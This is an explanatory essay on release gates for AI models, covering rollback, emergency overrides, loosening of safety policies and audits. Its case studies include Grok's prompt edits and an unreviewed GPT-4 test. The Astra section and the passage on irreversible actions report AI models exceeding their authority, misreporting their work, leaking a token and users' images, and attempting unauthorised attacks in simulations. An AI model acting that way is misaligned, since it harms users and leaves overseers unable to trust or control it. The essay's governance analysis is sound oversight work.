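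A staged rollout won't catch everything. A fault in 1 of every 10 million conversations would appear about once in 100 days at the 1% stage, and a single such conversation might cause serious harm if it helps somebody carry out an attack. A staged rollout also finds only problems that show up in what the developer measures. Users in the small early release of GPT-4o liked the new version, but users' liking for sycophantic answers is part of the problem with sycophancy.

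### Rollback in a simulated robot

To learn something about a new version without exposing any users, a developer can run it next to the old one on the same requests and discard its answers. This is *shadow deployment*, and it is one step in a process that Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, designed for upgrading a robot's skills. A new version of a skill is always in one of eight states: registered, validated, sandboxed, shadowed, active, demoted, rejected or rolled back. Before it becomes active, the system checks four things:

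- The robot's other software can still call the skill.
- The existing safety rules still cover everything it does.
- It behaves roughly as the system expects.
- The robot could recover if it failed.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. They wrote harmless upgrades and deliberately faulty ones, then compared three approaches over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment with 15 random seeds.

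| Result in the last round | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Governed upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The governed process had no unsafe activations in any round, but it kept only about a quarter of the gain from upgrading. It completed 1.9 percentage points more tasks than making no upgrades, while immediate replacement completed 7.4 points more. Qin and colleagues describe the governed process as preserving most of the benefit of upgrading, which these results don't really support. The difference between the two upgrade methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.094), and with 15 seeds the true difference could be smaller or larger.

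Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case in which a skill kept retrying under live timing. Sandbox tests had missed all of these.

Rollback was less reliable. The researchers disturbed upgraded skills after activation, for example by adding sensor noise or delaying the arm's movements, and counted how often rolling back restored a safe, working state. The abstract gives a success rate of 79.8% and the results table gives 79.6%, based on 48 attempts with each of five seeds. The researchers estimate that only 58.3% of rollbacks would have succeeded without the check on recovery before activation.

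These figures are weak evidence of how often a rollback would fail at an AI company, because the arm was simulated, the researchers created the faults themselves, and sending requests to an older language model is simpler than restoring a moving robot. But they are a good reason to keep the off switch separate from rollback and to test recovery before release. The guard on releasing Atlas could require engineers to have practised the rollback with this exact bundle in the past month. For a first release, they would practise switching Atlas off instead.

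### What nobody can reverse

Switching off a model stops what it would have done next. Some of what has already happened can't be undone.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a release that can't be rolled back. In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report, quotes him as saying that weights can't be recalled once they are out. Publishing weights should therefore have the strictest guard. A staged rollout offers no protection, because even one download puts the weights beyond recall.

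A model's completed actions are also permanent, though the developer can sometimes limit the consequences. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository. A company can cancel a token within minutes, but it can't do the same for the private images from ChatGPT users that, according to Kahn, OpenAI's agents leaked to the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If a model can act outside its sandbox, the register should therefore link to a log of those actions, so that the people who suspend the model know whom to warn.

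The third kind is easy to miss. Suppose version 4 of Atlas wrote some of the training data for version 6 and graded answers during the training of version 7. Rolling back from version 4 to version 3 leaves both of its descendants in place, possibly with the same fault. Let D(t) be every version that depended on t's weights, outputs or grades, directly or through other versions. A suspension should then cover all of them:

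R := R ∪ {t} ∪ D(t), s := none

Some of the descendants will be fine, and reviewers can approve those again. But the developer can compute D(t) only if it has recorded what each model's outputs were used for. According to the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend designing the training process so that the company can easily identify every downstream use of a misaligned model and remove the effects. This works only for uses inside the company. If customers have posted the faulty version's answers online and another developer has trained on them, neither company's register will show the connection.

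## Overrides, waivers and changes to the rules

Suppose Atlas starts showing customers pieces of other people's private conversations, and every approved version has the same flaw, so a rollback would not help. Engineers repair the bundle in three hours, but the review takes ten working days. Under the rules so far, the developer must either switch Atlas off for two weeks, which would cut off a hospital that relies on it, or leave the flaw in place. When a state machine allows no exceptions, people tend to make them without recording them. A well-meaning engineer may copy the repaired weights to the servers by hand, which is a silent skip, and her colleagues then know that it works.

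### An emergency override as an event

The remedy is to give the exception its own event, with a guard that people can satisfy quickly but not easily without others noticing. Let b be the digest of the repaired bundle, o the override record and E a short list of people who may sign in an emergency. The limits are made-up examples.

```
o.bundle = b  ∧  o.state = this server's state
∧ o.failed = the clauses of the ordinary guard that are false for b
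∧ o.reason is not empty
∧ at least two people in E have signed  ∧  o.requester has not signed
∧ now ≤ o.expiry ≤ o.issued + 72 hours
∧ someone independent of the release team has received notice
∧ o.review ≤ o.issued + 7 days  ∧  o.reviewer has not signed
∧ no earlier override has an overdue review
```

Software should fill in the list of failed clauses, because signers may otherwise excuse a failed test when they think they are excusing a late report. The notice clause requires proof that the message arrived, but not a reply, so a sleeping board member doesn't delay the repair.

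If the review is missed, software can still stop the bundle after 72 hours and block any further override until the review is done. That block could hurt in a second emergency, but switching Atlas off is always possible.

The invariant from the rollback machine, s = none ∨ (s ∈ A ∧ s ∉ R), becomes false as soon as an override succeeds. If O is the set of override records, the new invariant is:

s = none ∨ (s ∈ A ∧ s ∉ R) ∨ ∃o ∈ O : o.bundle = s ∧ now ≤ o.expiry

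The last part becomes false when the override expires, so the servers have to stop the bundle then. A lease that expires at the same time as the override can make them stop it.

Ten 72-hour overrides in a row would keep an unreviewed bundle in service for a month, so the developer should also limit the number of overrides for each bundle and closely related bundles. No override should permit publishing a model's weights, since they can't be recalled after a later review.

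### Overrides, waivers and amendments

An override lets one release through while the rules stay the same. Two other exceptions are easy to confuse with it.

| | What changes | Whom it covers | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Nothing in the rules | One release of one bundle | After hours or days | Atlas gets an urgent repair before its review |
| Waiver | One condition no longer applies | Every bundle in a named group | On a set date | Customer versions skip the German safety test while its grader is broken |
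| Amendment | The rules themselves | Everyone | When somebody amends them again | The test allows two harmful answers instead of none |

With waivers, each clause k of a guard becomes "k is true for b, or an unexpired waiver covers k and b". Waivers can be dangerous in combination. For example, one manager might waive the human test because the automated test covers the same risk, while another waives the automated test because people check the same thing by hand. The guard on granting a waiver should include a check of the waivers already in force.

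Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains something close to a waiver. The company's fine-tuning products filter harmful data and test whether a customer's version has kept its harmlessness training. Anthropic turns this tooling off in very few cases. It negotiates each one individually and considers only extremely low-risk uses involving company personnel. The policy gives no expiry date for these exemptions.

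The same policy also lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve interim measures when required safeguards aren't ready. These measures must provide the same assurance as the missing safeguards, so approving them changes how the condition is met but doesn't waive it.

### Passing a gate by changing it

The Atlas test limits how many harmful answers the model can give. Atlas gives four, and the people who want to release it can also change that limit.

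| Step | Event | L | Harmful answers | Is the release guard true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test Atlas | 0 | 4 | No |
| 2 | Amend the limit | 5 | 4 | No, because approval is missing |
| 3 | Approve Atlas | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Release Atlas | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The outcome is the same as if the team had ignored the test, even though every guard was true when its event happened. The log is accurate and passes trace replay, and the invariant "every public version meets the current limit" always holds.

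To rule this out, the machine has to remember the old limit. If L₀(b) is the limit in force when testers first tried b or a close relative, the guard should require:

harmful(b) ≤ min(L, L₀(b))

A looser limit then applies only to later models, while a stricter one applies immediately. If the old limit was a mistake, a reviewer who took no part in the amendment can sign a record that resets L₀ for that bundle. The people who approve amendments should not also request releases, and a looser rule should take effect only after a public waiting period of, say, 30 days.

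### Old approvals under new rules

Applying any of this requires the register to record which rules were in force at each moment. Let n be the current version of the rules, and let every approval record r store the version it relied on as r.rules. When n changes, the developer has two simple options.

If old approvals stand, the server checks only that r was valid under r.rules. Nobody has to repeat any work, but if the developer tightened the rules because attackers had found a way around the old test, every model that passed that test would stay in service.

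If everyone must renew, the server requires r.rules = n. This closes that gap, but even a correction to a footnote would then shut down every product at once. Rules can also change quickly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it 37 days later, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. A developer with 12 bundles in service and ten-day reviews would need 120 working days of review for each round of renewals. Finishing a round within those 37 days would take more than four full-time reviewers.

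It is better to run the new guard on the old evidence. Bundles that pass get a new record automatically. Those that fail, or lack evidence the new rules require, get a fixed period to complete a review before the servers stop them. If the amendment responds to a known attack, that period should be very short.

### Changes that can only tighten

A developer might let software amend the rules by itself, for instance by adding a test after an incident, provided it can only make them stricter. For a release guard G, stricter means:

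∀b : G_new(b) ⟹ G_old(b)

Any bundle that passes the new guard would also have passed the old one, so an automatic change can never let through a bundle that people had decided to keep out. For suspension, the direction is reversed, as it was for missing evidence, so anything that would have passed the old guard must also pass the new one.

Automatic rule changes gradually block more harmless bundles. If each change blocks 5% of them at random, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, can still pass after 20 changes. Overrides will then become the usual way for staff to get bundles through. Expiry dates for the added rules aren't a neat solution, because a rule that expires by itself is an automatic loosening. A person has to decide whether each added rule stays.

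Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a mild limit on changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.

### Anthropic's amendment of February 2026

Version 3.0 loosened a much larger promise. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training equally or more capable models until that security was in place. If interim measures couldn't make a deployed model safe enough, Anthropic would replace it with a weaker one.

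The new text lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, for now one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year:

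- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

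As guards, these two promises handle missing evidence unsafely. Neither applies if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers went ahead, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic adds that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet, citing RAND's description of the strictest security standard for model weights as "currently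 not possible".

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that another reason was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since crossing it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Such an incentive can bias the evidence used to evaluate a guard.

Williams and Freund also give the case against the change. Dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment won't provoke the same reaction. Some people have lost trust in the company, and other developers may cut their own commitments without adding anything. Williams and Freund still came to a more positive view, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because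 they value the new risk reports. However, those reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

In the terms used for Atlas, this was an amendment, made openly and with a change log. It differs from the four-step example because Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher levels, so no model was waiting at the gate. The separation of roles is weaker because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also make the final decision on development and deployment plans. The board must approve any amendment, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the same day, so the public may get no advance notice.

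Version 3.0 is stricter about one kind of exception, requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's added risk relatively small. Anthropic must also track departures from the safeguards it has described, but it generally reports them in the next risk report, which could be months later.

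By July, version 3.4 said that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. A programmer could implement that commitment only as a record that someone had considered pausing.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's policy already had an exception clause before 2026. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, from 2023, which allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception a great deal. By version 2.2, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

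OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer and says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar protections.

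OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding, but a clause of this kind ties a developer's minimum standard to what its least careful competitor does. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman in September 2026 as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The clause is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the adjustments it permits are very small.

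### How much to leave to judgement

People who write safety rules for AI are guessing about systems that don't exist yet, and a wrong rule can do harm. An early version of Anthropic's policy required thorough assessments every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests, so it changed the interval to six months. A developer that must follow its rules to the letter will assign its best people to outdated threats. It might also stop for a year at a threshold that turns out to mean little, while a careless competitor takes the lead. Developers with discretion do sometimes stop. OpenAI halted its most capable models in September, although no published threshold forced it to, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier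 models by six weeks, independently of any security incident.

The case for binding rules starts with the incentives of the people who decide whether to pause. They have money, reputation and years of work at stake, so they are under the same pressure as a team writing a safety case just before a launch. If they can break a promise whenever keeping it looks unwise, the promise adds nothing to the judgement they would make anyway. Binding rules let staff refuse an order, let outsiders identify a breach, and give competitors some reason to think their restraint won't be wasted. The pauses of 2026 don't settle whether rules should be binding, because the companies chose when to start and end them.

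Much of this conflict goes away if the developer commits more firmly to the procedure for changing the rules than to the rules themselves. For example, it can allow itself to change a threshold, but only with 30 days' notice and an independent signature, and not for a model that has already failed. These limits don't depend on a correct forecast about AI. They wouldn't stop a board that is determined to loosen the rules, but everyone else would have 30 days to object.

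### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

A company's own procedures can't solve the collective action problem, because they bind only that company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes common standards instead. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the post to 30 November and names Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its authors. They suggest limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also suggest that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test should be whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable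 standards.

The proposed measure is *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. It reflects how well a model predicts text. For N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. With an invented limit of 0.70, the guard on continuing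 a training run would be:

log-perplexity > 0.70 ∨ milestone reached

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers use different test data, and the figures he published come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders don't have. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Developers would also have an incentive to choose test data that their models predict badly, whereas on most benchmarks companies want to look good.

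Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Shared thresholds could also bring into effect promises that currently depend on each other. Suppose developer X will commit to a limit once Y has, and Y will commit once X has. Neither has committed at the start, so both guards stay false, even though both companies would accept the limit. A joint signature solves this by committing both in a single event. Anthropic's second promise to delay similarly depends on its competitors, and a common standard with outside checks could supply the evidence it requires.

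OpenAI's post doesn't specify who would measure the models, who would judge the safeguards, what would happen to a developer that crossed a limit early, or who could change the limits. If every developer reached 0.70 in the same year and all voted to lower it to 0.65, they could continue training without violating any guard.

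## Release gates in practice, and how to audit them

Someone has to check that developers keep to any limit they share, and that each company keeps to its own internal gates. Few skipped gates are publicly documented. In the best-documented cases, the company explained what had happened after users or employees noticed something odd, so there are probably other skips that nobody noticed.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

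xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let anyone read the system prompt of its Grok chatbot. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new line in the prompt, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes one of xAI's founders, Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should".

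That is a generous reading, because the edit created a new release bundle and released it to the public in one step, without the new prompt ever being a candidate awaiting approval. Apparently no software required a second person to agree. The open prompt helped people find the problem, but only after Grok had begun to filter its answers.

It happened again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things, such as business software. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. So in May xAI had a guard, but no enforcement point that covered every way of editing the prompt.

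It's hard to say whether this was a silent skip. xAI knew roughly when the change was made, so some system had probably recorded it. But the company gave no details of how the edit got past review, and a record of the edit wouldn't necessarily show that approval was missing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) confirms that xAI investigated and reversed the change.

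xAI promised three improvements. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers, and publish its prompts on GitHub. The added checks matter most, because they could stop the next edit before it reaches users. Publishing the prompts is less useful than it looks. Readers can see the text that xAI put on GitHub, but they can't confirm that the bot is using it. An employee who gets around the review could change the live prompt and leave the published one alone.

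### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says its processes date from 2021, and it describes capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later told the *New York Times* that some OpenAI employees believed the test version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

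A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the version of the article that NZ Herald carried includes only this denial. Microsoft reversed itself after the article appeared. In the updated article, which JL (2024) reposted, the same spokesman said that "after more research" the company had found "a small flight" (a trial on some of its live users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but it gave approval later.

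"Review comes before release" is a safety property, and Microsoft violated it when the first Indian user got an answer from the model. The later approval doesn't undo the violation. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. If he is right, the board failed to act on evidence that justified a suspension.

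Part of the problem may have been the lack of a separate state for limited external use. People can easily disagree about whether a small trial counts as a "first release", and a separate state with its own guard would have settled the question in advance. There was also no enforcement point on Microsoft's servers, and a check on the developer's own servers can't stop a partner from running the model.

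Two years after the test, Microsoft needed "more research" to establish which model some of its users had been talking to. With a register of served bundles, the spokesman could have looked this up before issuing the false denial. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before its strange conversations made headlines. Around the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release, according to Semafor. Even if that was true of the main launch, his statement left out the earlier test.

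OpenAI's directors were no better informed. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman briefed them for many hours without mentioning the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about "the breach" when an employee took her aside after a meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. These are journalists' accounts of private meetings, but they are still a good reason for directors to ask for the signed records instead of a summary from the person who wants the release.

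### GPT-6.1 Astra, a gate that held

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a gate that worked. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, which would have been an attractive time to announce a new model.

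According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the tests found that the model sometimes exceeded its authority, misreported its work and used external tools when that was unsafe. The model was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A guard that averaged its test results could have missed the faults.

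This model failed on behaviour that OpenAI had thought to measure, unlike the GPT-4o update that the company had to reverse in 2025. The guard was false, so OpenAI did not release the model externally. But the "bar" is not public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same one to earlier models. Mint notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

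The case also provides no evidence about whether the servers would have blocked the release, because managers decided against it and nobody tried to go ahead anyway.

Rai reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when it releases models to users. This suggests that a model can pass the internal gate and fail the external one. OpenAI says it has introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models, though it's unclear how GPT-6.1 Astra did on it. A lower internal bar would be a mistake for a model that exceeds its authority, because staff may give it access to code and infrastructure that no customer's copy can reach.

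OpenAI also enforced a gate on training. It says the large reinforcement-learning run that it had kept on hold restarted on 28 August, under stricter requirements for the training environment.

| Case | What happened | Was it silent? | How it came to light | What a state machine would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, 2022 | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on the public before the joint board had reviewed it | Apparently, as far as the board was concerned | Users reported strange answers, and a former employee later spoke to the press | A limited test would have been a separate state, and Microsoft's servers would have needed an approval record to enter it |
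| Grok, February 2025 | An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone | Partly. The new text was public, but nothing marked it as unapproved | Users read the prompt | The edit would have created a candidate bundle, which could not serve users before approval |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone got around the review of prompt changes | Unclear, because xAI hasn't said what its logs showed | Users saw irrelevant answers about South Africa | The servers would have refused a prompt that no approval record covered |
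| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI decided not to release a model that failed its tests | No | The press reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Very little, though a record of the failed conditions would show what a later version has to fix |

### Start from the servers

An auditor might naturally begin with the release log and check that each entry has an approval, but unlogged releases won't be in it. If a company had made 50 approved releases and ten unlogged ones, she would find 50 entries, 50 approvals and no problems. A release audit should therefore start with what the servers are running:

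1. List every server that can answer users. The list should come from sources the release team doesn't control, such as cloud bills and network routing tables, and it should include partners' servers.
2. Read the digest of the bundle on each server without advance notice. The auditor should use her own tool, or a signed measurement from the hardware if the servers support it.
3. Match each digest to an approval record, then repeat the checks on signatures, state, expiry and revocation. A bundle without a valid approval needs a valid override. If it has neither, the auditor has found a breach.
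4. Work in the other direction from a sample of approval records. Confirm that the evidence existed before anyone signed, that it met the threshold, and that the signers had the authority to approve the release.
5. Try to load a harmless bundle that has no approval. The server should refuse it.
6. Read complaints from users and staff about sudden changes in behaviour, and find out which bundle was running at the time.

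The last step takes little effort and would have been useful for the Bing test and the May change to Grok, since users noticed strange answers in both cases.

Step 2 should cover every server. Suppose five of a company's 2,000 servers are running an unapproved bundle as part of a small trial. If the auditor inspects 100 servers at random, she has only about a 23% chance of finding any of the five. Software can read the digests, so there is little reason to inspect only a sample.

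A single visit also misses anything that has already ended. Suppose an unapproved version of Atlas is public for three days in a 90-day quarter. If the auditor makes 12 checks at random times, the chance that at least one falls within those three days is:

1 − (29/30)¹² ≈ 0.33

The auditor would need 68 checks to raise her chance of catching the three-day release to 90%. It's much better to have software read the digests every hour and send them straight to a store that the release team can't edit. The release would then appear in about 72 readings.

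### How many transitions to check

Matching digests is automatic, but somebody has to read the evidence behind an approval, and that takes time. A company with thousands of customer fine-tunes will probably need to sample them. If 2% of transitions lack a valid approval, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The auditor has about a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A sample of 149 would raise the chance of detection to 95%.

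If a sample of 100 transitions contains no invalid ones, the true rate of invalid transitions could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule. In a company with 5,000 transitions, that would be almost 150 invalid ones. A clean sample is reasonable evidence that the process usually works, but it doesn't show that nobody has ever skipped it.

Random sampling is particularly bad at finding a single serious breach. If one transition out of 400 is invalid, a random sample of 100 has a 25% chance of including it. The invalid transition could be the public release of the company's most capable model, so the auditor should check every transition that could do great harm and sample only the rest.

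| Type of transition | How many to check |
|---|---|
| Publication of weights | All |
| Public release of a frontier model | All |
| First internal use of a frontier model | All |
| Overrides and waivers | All |
| Return to service after a suspension | All |
| Approvals of customers' versions under a class approval | A random sample of at least 149 |
| Changes to prompts and filters | A random sample, plus every change shortly before a spike in complaints |

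The auditor has to choose the sample herself, after the period has ended. If the company knows in advance which 149 transitions she will read, it can make sure their paperwork is in order. She also needs to draw the sample from a complete list. The release log is incomplete, so the list should combine the log with every change that appears in the hourly readings.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

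The people who skipped a gate may be able to edit the log afterwards. A *tamper-evident log* makes such edits detectable by linking each entry to all the earlier ones. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, the log stores a running hash with each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and entry 40 records that reviewers approved Atlas on 3 March. If somebody changes the date to 1 March, h₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it up to h₁₀₀₀, because each hash depends on the one before it.

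The hash chain alone protects very little. The company controls the log, so it can recompute all 961 hashes in well under a second and present a consistent log. The chain is useful only if someone else already has a copy of h₁₀₀₀. The company should therefore send the latest hash to the auditor at regular intervals, say every hour. Each hash commits the company to the whole history up to that point and reveals nothing useful about what the entries contain.

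These hashes can also show the order of events. If the hash the auditor received at noon covers an approval, that approval existed by noon. If her readings show that the bundle first reached a public server at 3 p.m., she knows the approval came first without trusting the company's clock. This would make it hard to pass off a retroactive approval, like the one for the Indian test, as a prior review.

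| What somebody does | Does the log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an entry after the auditor has received a hash that covers it | Yes |
| Adds an approval today and dates it last month | Yes, because last month's hashes don't cover it |
| Edits an entry before the next hash goes out | No |
| Records "tests passed" when nobody ran the tests | No |
| Releases a bundle without making an entry | No |
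| Shows different logs to two auditors | Only if the auditors compare hashes |

A tamper-evident log proves only that the history hasn't changed since the auditor received the hash. The history may already have been false or incomplete by then. The readings from the servers can reveal missing releases, but to find false entries the auditor has to check the log against the original test results.

### Outside reviewers and employees

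An auditor who works for the release team's manager has a reason to be lenient, so outsiders should do at least part of the audit. Developers already use outsiders to test models. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside assessments and supports more detailed publications by the assessors, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. But testing a model is different from auditing its release, because an assessor can establish that a model refuses dangerous requests without learning whether the company is serving that same bundle to the public.

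Outsiders have begun to examine companies' internal controls as well. According to The Straits Times, a 2026 review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but the reviewers had not verified the company's fixes. An audit contract should include a second visit to check fixes. It should also let the auditor publish her main findings without the company's permission, with at most a short delay if a flaw can still be exploited. Letting the company review the report for accuracy can correct mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute embarrassing findings.

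The auditor should report directly to the board of directors. OpenAI's directors didn't learn about the Indian test from the chief executive, and an audit report sent through him might not have reached them either.

Employees are also an important source of evidence, especially about events that were never logged, but they take a risk when they speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. In an open letter, he and other current and former employees called for an anonymous reporting process and an end to agreements that silence staff. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for reporting concerns.

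Someone who wants to report a manager may not trust a hotline that leads to the company's managers, so the auditor should have her own confidential channel. She should also ask a random selection of engineers the same question each time: "Do you know of any way to change what users get without going through the release gate?" The engineers who maintain the deployment scripts are likely to know of a way, and asking them takes an afternoon.

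### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI regulate release decisions mostly by requiring developers to write down their procedures and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

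SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but it forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. A developer that tells the public every release passed review therefore has a legal reason to make sure this is true.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and its chapter on safety and security contains something close to a release gate. A company that signs the code agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes this decision itself, though it also sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office and generally has to involve independent outside evaluators.

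New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks, and it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

None of these three texts requires anyone to check the bundles on a company's servers against approval records. A developer could add that check to its own framework, and California's law would then require the developer to carry it out. Unfortunately, this duty to follow their own frameworks also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, since a precise guard is much easier to violate than a general promise to review the evidence.
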